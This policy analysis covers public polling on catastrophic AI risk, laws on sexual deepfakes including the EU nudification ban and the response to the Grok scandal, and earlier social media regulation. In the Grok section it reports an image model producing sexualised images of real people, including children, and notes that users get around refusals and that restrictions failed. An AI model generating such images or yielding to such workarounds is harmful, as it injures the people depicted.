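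Concern has also risen unevenly across the political spectrum since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that it rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026 among liberals, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. The same month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

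### The reported collapse in concern about loss of control

A reported fall in concern about loss of control, from 67% to 36%, seems to contradict the other statistics. The figures are attributed to the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that studies public opinion on AI. The fall would be far larger than any change in YouGov's series, but nothing shows that the 67% and 36% figures come from the same question, the same countries or comparable samples.

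What is known about Seismic's surveys gives reason to doubt that concern about AI has collapsed. Seismic Foundation (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. *Under ytan* (2026), which the Swedish think tank Futurion produced with Seismic, drew on a survey in Sweden, so comparing the two would measure differences between countries as well as any change over time. Futurion also found that Swedes were more negative about AI's effects than people in the five countries surveyed the year before, which is the opposite of a collapse.

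Counting answers differently could produce a drop of that size with no change in opinion. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025) reported that 85% of 1,509 American adults were concerned about losing human oversight. That figure falls to 58% without the 27% who were only "somewhat" concerned, and to 31% if only the "extremely" concerned are counted. The drop from 67% to 36% should not count as evidence of a trend until someone can show the questions behind both figures.

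### What comes to mind without a list

A poll question that mentions both AI and extinction prompts respondents to connect the two. Elsey and Moss avoided this in the summer of 2024 by asking 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work. After weighting the answers to match the adult population, they estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. The estimates were 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics and 25% for cosmic events such as asteroids.

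In 2023, YouGov gave the British public a list of possible causes and let people choose up to three; 17% chose AI or robots. People chose about two each, whereas nearly everyone in Elsey and Moss's survey gave three answers, so we would expect most shares to be lower in YouGov's poll. The share for climate change was lower, at 38%, but the share for AI was almost twice as high as in Elsey and Moss's survey. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

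The share choosing AI was even smaller in a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, where Americans had to choose the single most likely cause. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports that only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. The AI shares of 4%, 9% and 17% come from different years and two countries, but AI is behind nuclear war in all three surveys.

This is a real gap by the standard of expert opinion. Coleman and colleagues list uncontrolled AI, nuclear war, runaway climate change and engineered pandemics as the causes that several experts consider most likely this century. British adults often named the last three but rarely named AI. They named asteroids, which are not on that list, almost three times as often as AI.

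Rethink Priorities' survey of Americans supports this. According to Wilson, 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, but 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Wilson argues that at least 22% ought to worry a lot. That doesn't quite follow, because worry is a mood as well as a judgment, and plenty of people accept that they may die of heart disease without dwelling on it. But the low level of worry does suggest that people pay little attention to the belief.

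All these surveys predate the warnings of September 2026. The claim that people rarely think of AI unprompted is well supported only up to 2024, and more people would probably name it today.

### High ratings and low rankings

The newest polling on priorities appears to refute the claim that the public underweights catastrophic risk. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted September 24–28. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said so of promoting innovation.

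But respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them very important. "Human control" is also a broad phrase. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to the reporters, said his main concern was job losses, including his own, and pictured self-driving trucks running day and night. He also brought up the killer robots of *The Terminator*. Someone like him could rate control and worker protection equally high without deciding which should come first.

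Polls that ask whether people agree with a statement have a similar problem. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a national poll that summer, 70% of American voters agreed. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Kestin and Soares surveyed people at a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about the same statement, and 93% of the 89 who completed both surveys agreed before the talk began. These people had chosen to attend a talk on that book, so they are not a representative sample of the public or of Harvard.

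Coleman and colleagues show how much the priority people give to preventing human extinction can depend on whether the question includes competing issues. When they asked Americans whether reducing the risk of human extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society, 62.7% agreed. When they asked a different group of Americans to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

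The researchers also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be the highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. Among the Americans, 71% set this threshold above their own estimate of the risk. These respondents were at least consistent in thinking extinction possible but not likely enough to be the highest priority.

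Whether a 30% threshold is too high depends on the standard. Expected value theory multiplies the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it is. If we count only deaths, two risks are equally serious when

p₁ × N₁ = p₂ × N₂

where p is the probability and N the number of people who would die. Suppose someone would give the highest priority to saving a city of one million only if its destruction were certain, so that p₁ = 1. With about 8 billion people in the world, the same expected number of deaths gives

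p₂ = 1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.0125%

By this estimate, a threshold of 30% is 2,400 times too high, even before we count future generations. But the calculation leaves out a lot, including whether spending money on the problem would reduce the risk. Many people also think they owe more to those who are suffering now. A person with such views can rank healthcare above preventing extinction without making a mistake.

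Coleman and colleagues tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In the first, half of 1,000 Americans considered the destruction of a city of a million people before they considered extinction. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other half. But when they divided limited resources between preventing extinction and five everyday issues, they favoured prevention no more than the other half did. In the second experiment, with 568 Americans, a short lesson in expected value changed neither the threshold nor the priorities, but it lowered people's estimates of the risk, which made extinction look less urgent by their own standards.

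The researchers conclude that these priorities are relatively fixed. Their own data suggest some caution, because priorities may resist argument and still depend heavily on how people are asked about them. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise the everyday issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise preventing extinction), the untreated group averaged 0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second. Both groups were Americans from the same online platform, two months apart. The gap between them was more than ten times as large as the effect of either treatment, and the most likely reason for it is that the questionnaires introduced extinction differently.

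People also want much more done than they think is being done. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' first study estimated that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risks and thought that it should spend 11%. So people give extinction low priority when it competes with everyday problems, but they still think that reducing the danger deserves substantial effort. These results concern extinction in general, and the public might rank AI differently from nuclear war.

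### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Critics of the extinction debate have argued for years that more public worry about extinction means less about deepfakes or lost jobs, as it would if attention were fixed. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

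Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real articles in the style of the *New York Times*. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. The adjusted P-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for testing many hypotheses.

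| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
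| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms would have fallen. Only one did, in May, and the same rating rose slightly in the larger June experiment. The other effects on immediate harm ratings were all increases, though most were too small to distinguish from chance. The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

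These findings leave open what happens in a legislature, because a voter can worry about two problems at once more easily than a committee can draft two bills in the same week. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result counts against distraction in individuals but does not settle how institutions divide funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Seeing a single set of headlines is also a poor approximation of months of news coverage.

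In Hoes and Gilardi's ratings from June 2024, Americans considered existential harms less likely than immediate ones, but rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. It is unlikely that people really think losing control of AI matters about as much as biased software. The scale is probably to blame, because someone who rates the impact of misinformation 8 out of 10 can rate human extinction at most two points higher.

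### Why belief rarely becomes a vote

The Argument's poll from early summer comes closest to testing whether people who believe in the risk also vote on it. Only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and some of those must have been thinking of jobs or data centers. In the same poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but a quarter of all voters thought so and left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction. Among everyone else, 5% or 6% put AI in their top two. These shares are approximate because of rounding, but the belief seems to have had almost no effect on which issues people considered important.

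Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. Jain compares this to abortion, where the full political damage to Republicans from overturning *Roe v. Wade* did not show up in polls until after the ruling. That is a reasonable guess about job losses, but it is less comforting about a catastrophe, which might leave no time for opinion to change.

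People may also stay passive because they see nothing useful to do. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans how much various actors could reduce the risk of extinction, on a scale from 1 to 7. Governments scored 5.78 on average, and typical citizens scored 3.04, the lowest of all. Theusch told reporters much the same about AI: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." People who fear AI are also not hypocrites for using a chatbot, since refusing to use it would not stop the next training run.

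Few people base their vote on catastrophic AI risk, partly because the parties give them little to choose between on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. A voter who wanted strict rules for frontier developers would have struggled to know whom to support. Catastrophic risk could influence more votes if one of the parties took up the issue.

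Of the four claims, the evidence best supports the one about how people vote and act, followed by the one about what comes to mind unprompted. People do rank catastrophic risk as a low priority, but showing that this is a mistake requires a moral argument as well as polling. The claim that people think catastrophe is improbable has the least support, so campaigners who focus on raising the public's estimate of the danger may be working on the wrong problem.

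Legislators would therefore find broad public approval for rules on frontier developers but little pressure to pass them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Politicians will probably lose few votes by ignoring that majority, but they may lose their seats if they ignore a data center dispute or a deepfake scandal.

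## Deepfake and intimate-image laws

Legislators have acted quickly on sexual deepfakes. The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, and an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect on December 2, 2026, less than a year after the Grok scandal began. xAI, which makes Grok, is a frontier developer, so these laws are a fair test of whether rules written for a visible harm can also constrain such companies.

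### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

President Trump signed the Act on May 19, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), its criminal provisions took effect immediately, and platforms had a year to prepare for the rest.

The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, punishable by up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and up to three if the victim is a child. This covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from real images. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime. The Act does not punish someone who makes a fake of an adult and keeps it private.

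The platform part depends on victims coming forward:

1. The platform explains in a clear notice how to ask for removal.
2. The person shown, or a representative, sends a signed request that identifies the image, states that its publication was not consensual and gives contact details.
3. The platform removes the image as soon as it can, and within 48 hours at most. It must also try to remove known identical copies.
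4. If the platform fails, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can seek the penalties available under its general consumer law.

As the legal reference site PolicyRisk explains, a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is not liable for the mistake, so it has little reason to contest a removal request.

The platform duties took effect on May 19, 2026. The next day, Newsroom America reported that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) announced a complaint site and suggested that platforms number each request so victims can track it. In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which covers platforms that miss the deadline. No FTC lawsuit against a platform under the Act appears to have become public by early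 December, so nobody yet knows how much a breach will cost.

A developer can comply with all of this without changing what its models can do. The duties apply to a service that "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content" (the Act, quoted by the law firm Nelson Mullins, 2025), so a company that only sells access to an image generator probably isn't covered. A company that also runs a social network, as xAI does with X, needs a notice, a web form, staff who act within two days and software that finds identical copies, but it doesn't have to change the generator. If someone enters the same prompt again, the generator produces a new image rather than an identical copy, so the victim has to file another request.

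This limits the Act as a safeguard against frontier AI, but it helps victims, because removal works the same way whatever model made the image, including an open-weight model run at home.

### Other laws, from sharing to making

The table orders the main laws and bills roughly by how far their duties extend, from the person who shares an image back to the company that makes the tool.

| Law or bill | What it does | Who has to comply | Status |
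|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, United States | Forbids publication and requires removal on request | People who publish; platforms | In force, with platform duties since May 19, 2026 |
| US bill on unlicensed deepfakes | Requires removal of deepfakes that the person shown has not licensed | Platforms | Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it in June 2026 |
| British intimate-image offences | Forbid sharing, threatening to share, creating and requesting | Individuals | In force, with creation an offence since February 6, 2026 |
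| DEFIANCE Act, United States | Lets victims sue | People who make, share or solicit the image, or hold it to share | Senate passed it on January 13, 2026; no House vote by late November |
| Minnesota's nudification ban | Forbids "nudification" technology | Companies that offer it | Enacted; xAI sued in July 2026 to block it |
| Amended EU AI Act | Forbids selling or using systems that make such images | Providers and users of the systems | In force since December 2, 2026 |
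| Britain's Crime and Policing Bill | Forbids supplying nudification tools and possessing tools made for child-abuse imagery | Anyone who supplies or has them | Before Parliament in January 2026 |

The pending bill on unlicensed deepfakes, described in Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), would extend removal requirements from intimate images, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers, to a person's likeness in general. Like that act, it would apply the duty after content is posted.

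Bans on creation apply slightly earlier than bans on sharing. Under British rules set out by Ofcom, the communications regulator, someone who asks a chatbot for an intimate image of a colleague breaks the law even if nobody else sees the result. The American Act does not cover this case. The offence still falls on the person who asks, who is hard to catch if the image stays on a laptop.

The DEFIANCE Act would add a right to sue in federal court. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, victims could recover $150,000, or $250,000 if the image is tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and would have ten years to bring a claim. The defendant must have known, or recklessly disregarded, that the victim did not consent. A victim could argue that a developer "made" an image its model generated, but would then have to prove what the developer knew about one picture among millions,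 which is much harder than proving what an ex-boyfriend knew.

The DEFIANCE Act's main problem is time. Fight for the Future's campaign page *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* warns that supporters must start again if the House does not vote before Congress adjourns. Paris Hilton went to Capitol Hill on November 17 to press for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026).

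### What Grok did, and what changed

In late December 2025, xAI gave Grok the ability to edit pictures. Users of X found they could reply to a woman's photograph with an instruction and receive a publicly posted picture of her in a bikini or less clothing. Bloomberg's *Musk's X Probed by UK Over Grok's Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026) put the number of sexualised images in the thousands, and some showed children. Musk first joined in by having Grok put his own head on a bikini meme, and later warned that people who misused Grok would "suffer consequences" (Masnick, *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, 2026). Police have since arrested several people for using Grok to produce child sexual abuse material, and victims have sued xAI.

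Regulators reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12, and European authorities began inquiries under the EU's platform and data-protection laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*.

X announced its remedy on January 14. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, a law firm's summary, lists three changes. The Grok account would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing, X would block such requests in countries where the images are illegal, and only paying subscribers could use the account to create or edit images. All three limit a feature or who can use it, and none involved retraining the model. The country-by-country block shows this most clearly, because the model has the same ability in countries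 where X blocks the requests as in countries where it doesn't.

The limits also failed in some cases. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported Reuters' finding that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said outright that the subjects had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on Grok's platform. These failures show that xAI's first fix was inadequate, but they do not prove that a change to the model would have worked better, since users also get around trained refusals.

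According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator narrowed its case on October 14 to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a separate fault in its age checks. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional finding. X could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot's output only when users share it with each other or come across it through search. The Act applied to Grok because people posted the pictures on X, and it might not have applied to a similar model in a private app.

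The inquiry by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection authority, examines an earlier stage than the others. It covers Grok's development as well as its deployment, including whether xAI built in safeguards against harmful images made from personal data. Data-protection law can apply to development because developers may process personal data while building a model.

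### Bans on the tools

Most nudification services are small businesses, and using one takes little effort. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes signing up with an email address, getting the first few pictures free and needing only an ordinary portrait of the victim. Hardly anyone defends these services, but a ban is more difficult for general image models, which can do the same thing along with thousands of others.

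In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) has no sympathy for Grok but argues that Minnesota drafted its ban so broadly that it is "pretty clearly unconstitutional". If the courts agree, other states will probably have to write narrower bans, perhaps ones that exclude general models.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) forbids companies to sell or put into service an AI system whose purpose is to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also forbids a general system if its "design, training, architecture, capabilities" or features make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not added reasonable and adequate safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New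 AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €1.4 billion, which is more than a leading AI system costs to build.

In May, after negotiators reached a provisional deal, Euronews (2026) reported that developers of large models would have to build "permanent safety blocks into their core software". The final text is looser. Its list of possible safeguards includes some that change the model, such as cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, and others that don't, such as filters on prompts and outputs, limits on use, and abuse detection. Providers can choose among them as long as the result works, and the regulation states that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. xAI could probably comply by improving the measures it took in January.

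Enforcement has barely begun, so it is too early to judge the law. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The European Commission is already asking Google, Apple and Meta how the apps reach users through their platforms (Stanciuc, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Pressure on app stores may work faster than fining operators who are hard to find. The Commission is also consulting on guidelines for the ban until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

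### Testing models for abuse imagery

A provider that has to show its safeguards work must test them. But making or possessing child-abuse imagery is a crime in most countries, so a tester who gets a model to produce it may have committed an offence.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let authorised testers, including AI developers and child-protection organisations, check models for this ability without risking prosecution. The amendment would not require developers to test. Ofcom comes closer to requiring it, since it expects platforms to test generative models before deploying them and to keep monitoring them afterwards, according to *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, a guide by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. But this expectation applies to companies as platform operators, so a developer that doesn't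 run a platform can ignore it.

### Whether such duties could cover a dangerous model

Supporters of these laws can argue that they are a step toward rules on AI models themselves, and the EU's ban is a good example. It holds the provider responsible for what a system can produce, even before there is a particular victim, and the penalty is large enough to matter to a frontier developer. It also applies to open-source systems, which the AI Act otherwise largely exempts. Users who run an open model on their own computers can switch off any filter around it, so the safeguards that stay with the weights are those in the model itself, such as cleaned training data and trained refusals. For open releases, the ban therefore comes close to regulating how the developer trains the model. How close depends partly on whether removing those refusals counts as a "significant technical modification", because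 the ban does not hold the provider responsible for images that require one.

The EU ban covers only two kinds of material, so a model that could design a pathogen or break into a power grid would comply as long as it produced neither. Legislators could add to the list of banned practices, which the AI Act requires the EU to keep under review. They added the nudification ban within months of the Grok scandal. But the same wording would be hard to apply to biological or cyber capabilities. Defenders need the same skill at finding software flaws as attackers do, whereas nonconsensual intimate images have no legitimate use. It also takes an expert to judge whether laboratory advice would help build a weapon, while a moderator can recognise a forbidden image by looking at it.

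The standard of success would also have to change. The regulation treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent forbidden images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. If a filter stops 99.9% of a million attempts, about 1,000 images get through, which is terrible for the people in them but far better than a million. If the attempts were requests for help with a biological weapon, 1,000 successes could be catastrophic. No filter of this kind addresses misalignment or the use of AI to speed up AI research, since neither requires a malicious user.

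Deepfake and intimate-image laws mostly don't cover unreleased models. The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the DEFIANCE Act apply to what people do with images. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the EU still exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. But "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. A developer whose European staff used an internal model for its intended purpose might therefore fall under the ban, but its duty would be to stop that model from making intimate images.

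The British bill's offence on tools for making child-abuse images goes further than any of these laws, because it punishes possession with up to five years in prison, even if no one has released the tool. It covers tools "made or adapted" for creating the images, so it excludes a general model that happens to be able to create them. A similar law could forbid possessing a model adapted for building biological weapons. It would apply to whoever adapted the model, and usually not to the developer that trained it.

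## What public anger at social media regulated

Laws on sexual deepfakes are too new to have much of a record. Anger at social media is older and has led to laws on three continents and jury trials in the United States. Governments regulated personal data, illegal and harmful posts, and children's accounts. They did much less about the recommendation systems that choose what people see and the advertising that pays for them, though critics blamed these most.

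### What critics blamed

A recommendation system ranks posts by predicting what each user will do with them. In simplified form, a post's score is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the predicted probability of an action, such as liking, sharing or watching to the end, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. The company chooses the weights. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal documents in 2021 which revealed that from 2017 Facebook had counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. Its data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry face to zero.

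Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. The longer people stay on its platforms, the more ads they see and the more data Meta collects for targeting, so a less absorbing feed costs it money. If this incentive is the underlying problem, a platform could remove every illegal post and still keep a 12-year-old awake until two in the morning. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued instead that people would not keep using a product that gave them a bad experience.

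### What the laws covered

| Law | Main subject | What it does about recommendations and advertising | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | Personal data | Requires a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data to target ads | May 2018 |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Personal data | Lets people refuse the sale of their data | January 2020 |
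| Digital Services Act, EU | Illegal content and systemic risks | Makes the largest platforms assess the risks of their recommendation systems and offer a feed without profiling; bans ads targeted at minors by profiling | August 2023 for the largest platforms |
| Online Safety Act, Britain | Illegal content, and content harmful to children | Requires platforms to keep harmful posts out of children's feeds | March and July 2025 |
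| Social media minimum age law, Australia | Accounts of children under 16 | Nothing for older users | December 2025 |

Privacy law came first, and public anger explains only part of it. The European Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, six years before newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never installed the quiz app that collected it. The scandal mattered more in California, where public anger led to a law quickly because Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had already drafted one and was gathering signatures to put it to a popular vote. Facebook dropped its opposition in April 2018. In June, legislators passed a substitute within about a week so that Mactaggart would withdraw his version, which would have been harder to amend.

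The GDPR did affect the advertising business. In January 2023 Ireland's data-protection regulator fined Meta €390 million over the legal basis it used for personalised ads, and Meta later asked Europeans to either consent to tracking or pay for a subscription, but targeted advertising survived. The law also had a perverse effect at first. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites and found that, a week after enforcement began, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They mostly dropped small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated and the shares of Google and Facebook grew. Most of these changes faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising suppliers.

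The central case in Britain was that of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who killed herself in November 2017. The government had started work on internet safety shortly before her death, but her father put self-harm content at the center of the debate when he spoke publicly in January 2019, and the government published a plan for a new law that April. An inquest later heard that 2,100 of the 16,300 posts she had saved, liked or shared on Instagram in her last six months concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. The coroner found that such material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

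As the bill went through Parliament, ministers and campaigners added fraudulent advertising, age checks for pornography and new criminal offences. Campaigners later sought to extend the law to chatbots. In November 2022 the government dropped duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults, after critics said the duties threatened free speech. The duties to protect children took effect in July 2025, more than seven and a half years after Molly Russell's death. The Act regulates recommendation systems for children, but adults' feeds can still maximise engagement as long as platforms deal with illegal material.

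The EU's Digital Services Act has the broadest scope. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks its service creates, including risks to minors and elections, then reduce them and pay for an independent audit. In February 2026 the European Commission applied these duties to product design when it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law. The Act therefore covers recommendation systems, but companies write the first assessment of their own risks and can keep ranking by engagement if they manage those risks.

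### Early results of Australia's ban

Australia's parliament passed its ban in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced the bill. Since December 10, 2025, large platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. The idea has spread to Britain, where the House of Lords voted 261 to 150 for a similar ban in January 2026, according to a photo caption in Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026).

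The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online regulator, reported in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, nearly two for each of the country's roughly 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15. The ban clearly made companies do something they had not done before, even though they had long set their own minimum age of 13.

The number of deleted accounts is good evidence that a government can force platforms to act within weeks, but weak evidence about whether children are better off. The regulator acknowledged that some underage accounts remained active, and some of the deleted accounts were probably dormant. A child can also open a new account with a false age, borrow a parent's account or watch YouTube without logging in. An effect on sleep or depression would take longer to appear and would be hard to separate from other changes in children's lives. The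 ban also leaves the product unchanged for users who turn 16.

### Why Congress passed so little

Haugen's disclosures led to the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced in February 2022. Its main provision was a duty of care that would have required platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harms such as eating disorders and compulsive use when they designed features that minors use. The duty would have applied directly to recommendation systems.

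Civil-liberties and LGBTQ groups feared that state attorneys general would use the duty of care to make platforms hide material about sexuality. The sponsors therefore left its enforcement to the FTC, and several LGBTQ groups dropped their opposition. The Senate passed the bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. House leaders never held a floor vote, citing concerns about free speech, and the bill lapsed in January 2025. Blumenthal and Blackburn reintroduced it that May. In December, House Republicans advanced a version that omitted the duty of care and would have overridden state laws.

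Lobbying is part of the explanation. Meta alone spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024. Yet only three senators voted against the bill when they had to vote in public, which suggests that lobbying works best where a few leaders can stop a bill by not scheduling a vote. The same House almost unanimously passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Meta supported and which did not regulate platforms' feeds.

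Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 was also an obstacle. It generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. Judges dismissed many lawsuits early because of it, so companies rarely had to hand over internal documents and had little reason to accept regulation in exchange for legal certainty. Members of Congress from both parties wanted to change Section 230, but many Democrats wanted platforms to remove more content and many Republicans wanted them to remove less.

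The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits what Congress could do even if it agreed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform's choices in compiling a feed can be protected expression. Courts also blocked a California law on the design of online services for children. European legislators face weaker free-speech limits, which probably explains more of the difference in regulation between the continents than public opinion does.

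### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google's YouTube liable for the design of their products, something Congress had not done. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as Kaley or KGM, said that she had used YouTube from age 6 and Instagram from age 9 or 11 (reports differ), and that compulsive use had worsened her depression and poor body image.

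Her lawyers avoided Section 230 by suing over the product's features rather than the posts. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes their argument that infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters made the apps a "digital casino". The lawyers produced a Meta document about winning teenagers by recruiting them as "tweens". According to another memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13.

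*Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) explains that the companies' negligence only had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm to Kaley, not the sole cause of her illness. The judge told jurors to ignore the content she had seen. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said that she had watched its short videos for about a minute a day on average. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with Kaley, one more than necessary. They found that both companies knew or should have known that the design was dangerous to minors and had failed to warn of it.

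She won $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million. Meta's profit in 2025 was about $60 billion, according to Fortune (2026), so it earned that sum in under 40 minutes. The threat came from the roughly 2,000 related lawsuits. If Meta lost every one and paid the same amount each time, the bill would be

2,000 × $4.2 million = $8.4 billion

or about a seventh of a year's profit. That is a rough upper estimate, because other plaintiffs might have weaker cases and juries might disagree.

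Meta's main objection challenges the central legal theory by arguing that the trial evidence repeatedly tied Kaley's problems to the content she viewed and not to features such as autoplay (The Daily Record, 2026). The argument has some merit, since an endless feed holds people's attention only if the posts do. But Meta also chose to rank those posts by how well they would hold attention, and that choice is hard to classify as only design or only content. A coalition of advocates outside the industry also criticized the verdicts on free-speech grounds, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates* (2026).

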